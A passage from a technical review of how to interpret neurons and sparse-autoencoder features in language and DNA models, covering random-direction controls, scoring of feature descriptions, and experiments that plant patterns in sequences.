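To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets were chosen. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted sum of all 768 numbers), and the rest were ten random sentences from a corpus. Two annotators, from a group of six, judged whether each set had a pattern, such as a shared topic or sentence structure.

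| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were also about as strong for random directions as for neurons. When a set of ten sentences had a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and 5.1 for randomly chosen sentences.

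Across the four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. This average may come from far fewer neurons than the 25 "neurons" in the results. The published counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so each of these "neurons" seems to be a list from just one corpus.

### Why almost any direction gives a coherent list

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations, one of which is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could predict which corpus a sentence came from using only its vector, with high accuracy for most of the corpora. The same neuron's top sentences from Quora and from the novels therefore lie in different regions.

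This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist at all. The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Similarly, the ten most north-westerly houses in a country may well be in the same village and look alike, although nobody planned the village around that direction. Choosing another direction or another country leads to a different village.

To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarities among each list's ten sentences with the similarities between each sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full vector space. They scored the overlap between the two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). This supports the explanation, but both overlaps are small, so it is weaker evidence for their further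 claim that the patterns come primarily from such neighbourhoods.

The third explanation is that people see patterns that are not there. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. The annotators also differed, with one reporting an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

The effect persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the 1% of sentences furthest from the others, and also when they removed the furthest 10%, so a few unusual sentences probably don't explain it. In the Quora data, that 1% had filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

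### What a coherent list is evidence for

A clear pattern in a top-ten list is good evidence that BERT groups similar sentences, since only 14% of the random sets had one. But if 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions yield a pattern, finding one is not evidence that the network uses this neuron to represent it. Supporting that claim requires a test that gives different results for the neuron and for a random direction.

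Neurons may still be better than random directions, because with samples of 25 and 33, the study could have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points. The annotators judged only whether a list had a pattern, not whether the pattern predicted the rest of the neuron's activations. Unlike ordinary neurons, BERT's output numbers do not each pass through a nonlinear function, so there was less reason to expect any one of them to have its own meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe the illusion also occurs in two earlier layers, but they checked those only informally.

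They did find directions with a consistent meaning by looking at the whole range of activations instead of only the top. They sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. If the groups were ordered at random, the count would rise or fall steadily across them 1.7% of the time. In a single corpus, it did so for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and token. In all four corpora, it did so for 1.9% of pairs, or about 13,000, when chance alone would produce fewer than one. The tokens that showed this pattern for the most neurons included the quotation mark, "can" and "is".

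Most of the trends in one corpus do not hold in all four, but some do. A list of the ten sentences that activate a direction most strongly is a poor way to find the ones that do. If the direction mixes ten concepts, the list might contain one example of each, and an annotator would see no pattern even though every concept is real.

An analyst can easily run the same control on a DNA model by picking random directions in the layer, building a matrix from each direction's top-activating windows, and comparing the information content and database matches of these matrices with those of the real features' matrices. The random-weight filters in *QTFPred* served a similar purpose.

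### Features of an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a whole network. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of the trained and random models.

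For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The model was then scored on how well it could use the description to tell tokens that activated the feature from tokens that did not. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference in a single-layer model.

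Heap and colleagues also tested a version that replaced each token's input vector with new random numbers each time the token appeared. Scores fell almost to the level of guessing. This suggests that the other random models did well because a network usually receives the same vector each time it reads "bank", even if its weights are random. An autoencoder can then find a feature that activates on "bank". A description of that feature is easy to write and predicts its activations accurately, even though the network has learned nothing.

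Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores did not show by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. They used entropy, which is zero if all of a feature's activation falls on one token and three bits if it is spread equally over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

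A high average score therefore shows that the descriptions predict activations, but not that training produced the features. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. They recommend reporting a random network's scores alongside the trained network's. This comparison matters most for simple features, because a DNA model with random weights would probably also yield features for single letters, like the HyenaDNA feature that peaks at Cs.

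Heap and colleagues cite a contrasting result from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A single token of text often carries a concept by itself, but a chess concept such as a fork depends on the positions of several pieces.

### Using a more diverse corpus

One reply to the BERT result is to collect examples from a wider range of texts. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) make this argument for their study of GPT-2 and Pythia, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. For each neuron, they took the 20 most strongly activating prompts from a sample of 10,000 in The Pile, a collection of books, code, academic writing and other sources. Each of the 50 sets they counted drew on at least two of these sources, and 4.3 on average. A pattern that holds across several sources is better evidence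 than one found only in Quora questions.

But a list drawn from combined corpora can still come entirely from one of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence in one corpus's top ten activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence in the other's, so a top ten from the merged corpora would leave out the second corpus and the meaning found there. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that their lists could still mislead if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

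Separate lists for each corpus avoid this problem. If questions about songs, dated events and characters emptying their pockets appear side by side, the analyst can see that no single description fits. A broader corpus also doesn't remove the selection effect, because the list still contains only the strongest activations.

### Are sparse-autoencoder features cleaner?

Another reply is that the BERT experiment studied the wrong units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's 512 neurons and argue that each resulting feature is closer to having one meaning than a neuron is. They also say that a description should make sense on a diverse data set, including artificial examples written to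 test it, which is a suitable standard.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes later work from Anthropic, which reports that many features of a larger model respond to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. This is the right kind of evidence against the illusion, because the meaning stays the same when the data change. However, "many" is not a measured share, and the 2026 paper also notes that the claim that the features are interpretable relies on automated scores.

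In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores depend on what the autoencoder has learned. An autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's vector. Korznikov and colleagues trained versions for Gemma-2-2B with one of these parts wholly or mostly random. The language model GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each version, then used each description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. Half of the texts activated it, at varying strengths, so guessing would score 0.5.

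The fully trained version scored 0.90 on average, while a version whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores do not show meaningful learning, but the comparison supports this less strongly than it seems to. The constraint still allows a component of up to 0.6 in a new direction. More importantly, the encoder trained freely, and a summary of activating inputs describes what the encoder responds to.

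The version with a random encoder is therefore the more relevant control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, a much worse result. These features are similar to Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions, 82% of which had a coherent top ten. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the models and judges differ, but they suggest that a random direction can look meaningful at the top of its range while its description fails on other activations.

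An autoencoder can also score well without finding the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common, and the best design recovered 43%.

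Some features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that recur when researchers retrain an autoencoder have more accurate descriptions than features that do not. Descriptions of the recurring features more often concern how words function in context, while descriptions of the others tend to mention surface form, such as capital letters, prefixes and punctuation. Retraining the autoencoder is therefore a useful check before interpreting an individual feature.

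The evidence supports a modest version of the reply. Training the encoder makes features easier to describe, and the random-encoder control shows that this is not just an effect of reading lists of the strongest activations. However, none of these controls compares features with neurons, and when Kopf and colleagues compared them using PRISM, the neurons scored higher. Autoencoder features' weaker activations are also noisier than their stronger ones, as the feature for nuclear weapons shows.

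### Neurons that predict a particular token

Neo and colleagues' other argument is that they study neurons with a known effect. When a neuron in a language model activates, it adds its output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal vector. If the output vector closely matches the vector for a token such as "number", a positive activation makes that token more likely. Neo and colleagues call these next-token neurons and find them by calculating

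score = max over tokens t of ⟨w, e(t)⟩

where w is the neuron's output vector, e(t) is the vector for token t, and the brackets denote the sum of their products, number by number. They took the 40 neurons with the highest scores from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

An analyst can check a list of top activations against the neuron's output weights, which can be read without a corpus. In Neo and colleagues' examples, the neuron that predicts "number" activates before that word in contexts as different as "peaked at number one" and "mobile number". However, Neo and colleagues did not run the neurons on separate corpora, and they say they may have missed other behaviour by studying only the strongest activations.

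The argument is weaker for many newer models. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting neurons, describes a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output weights match "again". Its strongest positive activations have no obvious connection with that word. One is on "door" in a text that continues with "often", and another is on the end of "volcanoes".

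### Activations with different signs

The reason is that OLMo's neurons are gated. An ordinary neuron computes one weighted sum of its input, but a gated neuron computes two, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a nonlinear function:

activation = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Llama and Gemma models also have gated neurons, though Gemma uses a slightly different function. Swish(g) is close to g when g is large and positive. When g is negative, Swish(g) is slightly negative and never falls below about −0.28. Since u can also have either sign, there are four combinations of signs. The activation is positive when g and u have the same sign, which makes "again" more likely in this example, and negative when their signs differ, which makes it less likely.

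Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens and kept the 16 strongest examples of each combination. For the "again" neuron they found the following:

| g | u | Activation | Share of tokens | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Positive, up to 3.48 | 15% together with the row below | None obvious |
| − | + | Negative | | None obvious |
| + | − | Negative, down to −5.12 | 67.7% | An adverb usually follows, such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
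| − | − | Positive, up to 1.58 | 17.3% | "Again" often follows or would fit, as after "once" |

An ordinary list of the highest activations would contain only examples from the first row, which covers at most 15% of tokens and has no visible pattern. It would miss the examples related to "again" because their activations are smaller. This is likely for any gated neuron because Swish(g) is never lower than −0.28. With a negative g, an activation of 1.58 requires u to be −5.7 or lower, whereas with a large positive g, u can be much closer to zero.

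A list of the lowest activations would help, but it would show only the third row. Gerstner and Schütze see no obvious connection between the adverbs in that row and "again". The neuron may make "again" less likely where a different adverb fits better. One could test this by setting the neuron to zero in those texts and checking whether "again" becomes more probable.

The developers chose this one neuron to demonstrate their tool. Their reading of the examples is open to the same objection as any other top list, because random directions also produce coherent lists. The fourth row is more convincing than most because its pattern matches the output weights.

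The problem of sign does not affect features that have no negative activations, such as DNA filters that replace negative sums with zero and the usual sparse-autoencoder features. It does affect neurons in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that researchers have described with methods such as NeuronScope. It may also be one reason PRISM's descriptions predicted the activations of Llama's gated neurons less well than those of GPT-2 XL's ordinary neurons, although the two models differ in many other ways.

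## How can a summary be tested?

If a summary, whether a matrix or a sentence, correctly describes what activates a feature, someone who has only the summary should be able to predict which new inputs will activate it. Most published tests check such predictions. They cannot show why the feature activates or whether the model uses it. Answering those questions requires experiments that change the input or the feature.

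### Predictions on held-out inputs

An analyst can test a DNA matrix by building it from some chromosomes and sliding it along others, marking every window that scores above a chosen threshold. Holding out whole chromosomes is safer than holding out random windows, which could overlap the windows used to build the matrix. For text, the analyst holds out whole documents.

Suppose the held-out data contain 100 windows that activate the feature and 100,000 that do not. The matrix marks 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%. It also marks 1,000 (1%) of the others. Only 90 of the 1,090 marked windows activate the feature, so its precision is about 8%.

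| Windows in the test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 activating | 90% | 100% |
| 100 activating, 100 random others | 90% | 99% |
| 100 activating, 100,000 others | 90% | 8% |

A test on activating windows alone can't reveal the problem, because every marked window is correct. Even a threshold low enough to mark everything would give a perfect result. Adding 100 random windows hardly helps, since the matrix marks only about one of them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and inactive cases, doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is 94.5% in both the second and third rows.

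The imbalance is even greater for sparse-autoencoder features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) say in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that less than 0.01% of contexts activate a given feature. If one context in 10,000 activates the feature, a summary with the same recall and 1% error rate would have a precision of just under 1%.

Precision also depends on the threshold. If a stricter threshold marks 60 of the 100 windows and only 20 others, precision rises to 75%. It is therefore best to report both figures at several thresholds, on data where the feature is as rare as usual. Foote and colleagues reported both for their Neuron to Graph trees, but only on texts from each neuron's top 20.

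### Four scores for descriptions in words

A program can apply a matrix to new data, but a person or a language model has to apply a sentence. A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall. The four common scores differ in which of these errors they reveal.

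| Score | Task for the language model | Errors that lower the score | Errors that may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | Wrong tokens, omitted patterns | Too broad |
| Detection | Decide which whole texts activate the feature | Wrong kind of text, omitted patterns | Wrong token in the right text, too broad |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | Wrong tokens | Necessary context left out |
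| Clarity | Write texts that fit the description | Too broad, or wrong altogether | Too narrow, omitted patterns |

#### Simulation

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. Analysts usually calculate it on texts that activate the feature strongly, sometimes mixed with random ones. If every "stop" in those texts follows "don't" or "won't", a description that mentions only "stop" predicts the activations perfectly.

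False predictions may not lower the correlation much. Suppose a feature is equally active on 10 of 1,000 tokens and inactive on the rest, and the language model predicts equal activation on those 10 and on 10 others. Half of the predicted activations are wrong, but the correlation is still 0.70.

Simulation also costs more than fuzzing or detection. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation, $676 by fuzzing and $588 by detection.

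#### Detection and fuzzing

Detection tests a description by giving it to a language model along with a mixture of activating and inactive texts. The model predicts which texts activate the feature, but it does not have to identify the activating token. The description "legal text" can therefore score well even if the feature activates only on the full stops in legal documents.

Fuzzing tests whether a summary identifies the tokens that a feature activates on. A language model is given the summary and texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are in the right place. In EleutherAI's version, all the texts activate the feature, and 50 of 70 have correct marks. The summary "the word 'stop'" does well because the test contains no "stop" in a context where the feature is inactive. A model that called every text's marks correct would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI reports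 balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for that model. The difference matters in practice because EleutherAI found that its language model did very badly on the texts with incorrect marks.

#### Clarity

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, define clarity using texts that a language model writes to fit the description. If A is the share of pairs in which a generated text activates the feature more strongly than a random text from the corpus, then

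clarity = |2A − 1|

An A of 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8, and an A of 0.5, which is chance level, gives 0. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept with negative activations.

The printed formula counts a tie as a loss for the generated text. This matters for a sparse feature, which has zero activation on almost every random text. If the description is wrong, the generated texts have zero activation too, so A is 0 and clarity is 1, the best possible score. Counting each tie as half a win gives the correct clarity of 0. Many autoencoder features in the paper's results have low clarity, which suggests that its software counts ties as half wins, unlike the printed formula.

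Clarity exposes descriptions that sound plausible but are too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that a public catalogue describes as responding to web development instructions. Texts written from that description did not activate it. Texts about the programming language Dart and certain objects in its code activated it strongly. Another feature had the description "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

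A description can have perfect clarity even if it covers only part of a feature's behaviour. For example, suppose a feature responds to "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but the description mentions only "don't". Texts written from that description will all activate the feature, but none will show that "won't" works too.

### When the scores disagree

A summary that scores well on one measure may not score well on another. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of Llama neurons produced by a method that selects for simulation score. The 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity than the whole sample. Their purity, which falls when texts without the described concept also activate the neuron strongly, was lower than average.

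The choice of score also affects whether neurons or autoencoder features seem easier to describe. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Puri and colleagues found higher clarity for neurons (0.67 against 0.57) but higher purity for autoencoder features (0.69 against 0.61). Paulo and colleagues, who relied mainly on fuzzing and detection, found much higher scores for autoencoder features. PRISM's test, like clarity, used generated texts, and it favoured neurons. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a description can be good enough to identify the right texts in a corpus but not specific enough to write new ones from.

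Boggust and colleagues liken clarity to precision, and detection and fuzzing to recall. Three of the five comparisons in which their semantic regexes passed the test of equal accuracy were on clarity, which does not penalise a narrow description. This further weakens their claim of equal accuracy.

Test results also depend on which texts are sampled. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on ten texts from each tenth of a feature's activation range. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weaker activations. A test limited to the strongest activations would not have shown these misses.

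Scores for individual features can also be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored about 250 autoencoder features in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Reliability is 1 if every feature keeps its score and near 0 if the differences are noise.

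| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random sample of activating texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Different language model writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Description reworded | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. On a new sample of texts, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten no more than expected by chance. Average scores over many features changed much less. A single score is therefore weak evidence about a feature, and an analyst studying one feature should repeat the test on several large samples.

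Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable, partly because rewording a description changes its score so much. When Paulo and colleagues compared scoring methods with human ratings, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation, 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The two findings are compatible because the comparison covered 81 descriptions and did not measure whether the ratings would stay the same on new texts.

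### Near misses

Random inactive texts are a weak test because they rarely contain anything that a broad description would wrongly include. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", which occurs in one text in 10,000, while "stop" occurs in other contexts in one text in 1,000. A test with 50 random inactive texts has only about a 5% chance of including a text that contains "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" will therefore usually get a perfect score, although its precision in ordinary text is about 9%. If the analyst instead chooses 50 inactive texts that contain "stop", the description is wrong about all of them.

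The "belt" example from Puri and colleagues shows the same problem. A feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Clarity is low because most generated texts are about ordinary belts. Scores on natural text are high, probably because the sample contained few ordinary belts.

One way to find near misses automatically is to look for features with similar decoder directions. EleutherAI suggested using texts that activate a similar feature as counterexamples, but its early version did not fully account for texts that activate both features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing texts that activate a similar feature but not the tested one. It uses up to 50 of these per feature, along with 50 random texts that do not activate the tested feature. Two language models write the descriptions, and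 each tests the other's.

Testing a description against neighbouring features also shows whether it is specific to one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a description can be accurate for one feature and fit many others equally well. A test that uses only activating and random texts cannot detect this, but one that includes texts that activate some of the neighbouring features and not others can.

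For a DNA matrix, the obvious near misses are the 12 sequences that differ from TGAC by one letter. CGAG is also worth testing, because the matrix doesn't show whether the feature accepts both unusual letters together. Analysts should report results on near misses separately from precision on ordinary data, because they have deliberately made difficult cases more common in the near-miss test.

### Planting the pattern in new backgrounds

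Even near misses from a corpus come with their natural surroundings, which may be what the feature responds to. An analyst can remove this influence by placing the pattern in many unrelated sequences and averaging the change:

effect = (1/N) Σ ( f(xₙ with the pattern) − f(xₙ) )

Here xₙ is one of N background sequences, and f is either the feature's activation or the network's output. If f is the activation, the result is evidence about what the feature detects. If f is the output, the result describes the whole network and does not show which features are involved.

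The feature in the earlier example responds to TGA, although its logo also has a tall C in the fourth column. If planting TGAC in 1,000 random sequences raises the feature's average activation by 2.0, planting TGAA, TGAG or TGAT will raise it by the same amount, which shows that the fourth letter does not matter. Changing the T, G or A should reduce the effect.

Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues introduced this method, under that name, in *Global importance analysis* (2021). They applied the formula to the output of networks that predict how strongly proteins bind RNA. For the protein RBFOX1, they planted each of the 4,096 six-letter words in 1,000 artificial sequences of 41 letters. UGCAUG, the protein's known binding site, raised the predicted binding most. They then changed UGCAUG one letter at a time. The resulting changes in the average prediction correlated with laboratory measurements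 of how much such substitutions affect binding (p = 0.0015). The network had therefore learned something about how much each position matters, as well as which word is best.

Koo and colleagues also used the method to produce a matrix by aligning the ten words with the largest effects and weighting each word by its effect before counting letters. Because every word is tested in the same backgrounds, a letter cannot get a high value in the matrix just because it often occurs beside the motif in the data.

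In silico mutagenesis can miss a motif's effect when the sequence contains a second copy. Inserting a single copy into sequences that lack the motif avoids this problem, and inserting more copies shows how their effects combine. In the RBFOX1 network, the effects of separate copies roughly added up, but two copies very close together had a smaller effect.

#### Choosing the backgrounds

Random background sequences may already contain the pattern. For example, about 54% of random 200-letter DNA sequences with equal letter frequencies contain TGAC. If f is the highest activation anywhere in the sequence, planting another copy does not change f in those sequences, and the average effect falls to less than half of its true size. The analyst can remove chance copies before planting the pattern or measure the activation at the planted position.

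The backgrounds should also resemble real data in other respects. Koo and colleagues used seven kinds of background, including shuffled sequences, shuffles that preserve the frequencies of neighbouring pairs, and real sequences with different levels of measured binding. They reached the same conclusions with all seven. They note that this may be because their data came from an experiment with deliberately varied sequences, so other data sets need their own check.

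A motif's effect can also depend on its position. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, which describes networks for plant transcription factors, inserts each DNA motif at five positions in 1,000 sequences that the factor does not bind, and averages the results. *Modeling chromatin state from sequence across angiosperms using recurrent convolutional neural networks* tests 530 known plant motifs in both orientations at every position of 1,000 sequences of 600 letters, which would take about 630 million altered sequences if each motif were ten letters long. This paper ranks motifs by their largest effect at any position, which can favour a motif with one unusually high value over one with a consistent effect.

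#### Changing the context

A related test keeps the pattern and shuffles the letters on either side. If the activation stays the same, the pattern is enough to activate the feature. If it falls, the feature also depends on the surrounding sequence. Shuffling the pattern instead shows whether the surrounding sequence is enough on its own.

EleutherAI tested language-model features that activate on only a few different tokens by placing an activating token among 19 random ones and checking whether the feature stayed active. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of these features did, so a list of tokens describes them well. Features that don't stay active need a description that includes context.

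Analysts can also design the context to test a particular explanation. The protein VTS1 binds a short motif in the loop of an RNA hairpin. Koo and colleagues placed the motif in the loops and stems of artificial hairpins, and at the same positions in random RNA. Their network predicted the strongest binding when the motif was in a loop, although its input was only the RNA sequence, not its structure.

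For two motifs, the analyst compares the effect of planting both with the sum of their separate effects. *ChromBPNet* reports that the motifs of two DNA-binding proteins, FOS and TEAD, have a combined effect larger than this sum, but that they cooperate strongly only when they are 6 letters apart. Separate matrices for FOS and TEAD would not show this cooperation or its dependence on spacing.

#### Effects in the network and in the cell

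A pattern can strongly affect a network's predictions without reflecting biology. Koo and colleagues found that G and C near one end of an RNA increased predicted binding in networks for nearly all the proteins. They do not know why, but suggest that steps in the laboratory procedure could have produced this pattern in the measurements.

Testing the biology requires experiments on DNA in cells. *Identification of determinants of differential chromatin accessibility* did a laboratory version of planting. It inserted either seven copies of one motif or a combination of two motifs into 24 fixed DNA backgrounds that earlier measurements had shown to be neutral, then measured how open the DNA was in different types of cell. Some of the motifs came from a neural network, so the experiment directly tested the network's predictions.

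### What the feature does to the output

A feature can respond to one thing and promote another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language-model feature that activates on text about bidding and competition and makes the word "war" more likely. A description of its top inputs might omit "war", and a description of its output would omit bidding. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "bidding war".

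Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing a feature. In each case, GPT-4o mini wrote the description, but from different evidence:

- Top inputs: texts that activate the feature strongly.
- Vocabulary projection: the 50 tokens that the feature's vector promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, calculated by multiplying the vector by the model's output weights.
- Token change: the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most when the researchers force the feature to a high value on 32 random texts.

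They also combined the methods, either by giving GPT-4o mini all the evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions. They tested autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

For the input test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers forced the feature up or down while the model being studied continued short prompts, and did the same with two random features. Gemini then had to choose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

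The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. "Between layers" means the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, and "MLP" means the layers that contain the neurons.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma-2, between layers | Gemma-2, MLP | Llama-3.1, between layers | Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
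| Top inputs | 57, 49 | 50, 35 | 30, 72 | 86, 37 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50, 57 | 21, 37 | 18, 64 | 71, 46 |
| Token change | 45, 55 | 22, 40 | 21, 72 | 74, 44 |
| All evidence at once | 67, 65 | 56, 49 | 36, 71 | 86, 42 |
| Three descriptions joined | 58, 67 | 32, 50 | 29, 75 | 85, 45 |

Descriptions from top inputs did better than those from either output method on every input test. For the Gemma MLP features, though, they passed the output test 35% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. So a description that correctly predicts when these features activate may reveal almost nothing about how they affect the model's output.

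Gur-Arieh and colleagues state that the output methods did better on the output test for all models and feature types, but for the Llama autoencoder features, top inputs scored 72%, the same as token change and more than vocabulary projection. Combining the evidence usually helped, though vocabulary projection alone scored highest on the output test for the Llama neurons.

Some input scores are below 50% because an autoencoder feature can have zero activation on all ten sentences, and this tie counts as a failure. Comparisons within a column are therefore more meaningful than comparisons between autoencoder features and neurons.

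Evidence about a feature's outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had never activated on the texts in a public catalogue. For each feature, they built about 1,600 prompts from its output tokens and output-based descriptions, and they activated 576 of the features this way. Many of these activated on a single token placed after the marker that starts a text. Trying the same number of random tokens would show how many of these successes were due to chance.

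Paulo and colleagues found a similar separation between inputs and effects. They describe a feature that makes a Gemma model write words connected with reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects. A feature with a poor matrix or description may therefore still have a function, which the analyst would need to look for in the output.

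Forcing a feature to a high value shows what it can make the model do, but not how the model normally uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes this distinction for features related to sentiment. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, or make the model write positive text when forced to a high value, even if the model doesn't use it to judge sentiment. Testing whether the model does use it requires changing the feature while the model processes ordinary inputs.

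### A procedure for one feature

An analyst with one feature and a large set of sequences could proceed in this order. The software in *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe* includes filter matrices, attribution and experiments with altered sequences for DNA networks, so much of the work needs no new code.

1. Divide the data into two parts by chromosome or document. Use the first part to choose a threshold and build the summary, sampling windows from the whole range of activations. This supports a claim about the inputs that activated the feature in those data.
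2. Repeat the summary with another threshold and another corpus, and make summaries of random directions or an untrained network for comparison. A pattern that persists supports a broader claim about inputs. If the random controls produce equally clear patterns, clarity is not evidence that the network learned this feature.
3. Apply the summary to every position in the second part of the data, and report precision and recall at the feature's natural frequency. Good results show that the summary predicts activations on similar data. They do not establish detection, because the pattern may only accompany the real cause.
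4. Test near misses, including inputs that activate similar features. Correct predictions rule out some broader descriptions and give limited support to the claim that the feature detects the pattern.
5. Plant the pattern in at least two kinds of background and measure the feature's activation. Change each position in turn, then shuffle the surroundings. If the activation changes as the summary predicts, this is direct evidence of detection.
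6. Set the feature to zero on ordinary inputs that contain the pattern, and compare the change in the output with the change from removing other features of similar strength. A larger change supports the claim that the model uses the feature, but the feature may also respond to other patterns.
7. Plant the pattern again and measure the output, first normally and then with the feature held at its value from before planting. If the pattern raises the output by 0.30 normally and by 0.12 with the feature held fixed, 0.18 of the effect depends on the feature's response. This supports the claim that the model uses the pattern through this feature, at least in the backgrounds tested. If the effect stays at 0.30, the model may be using the pattern through other features.
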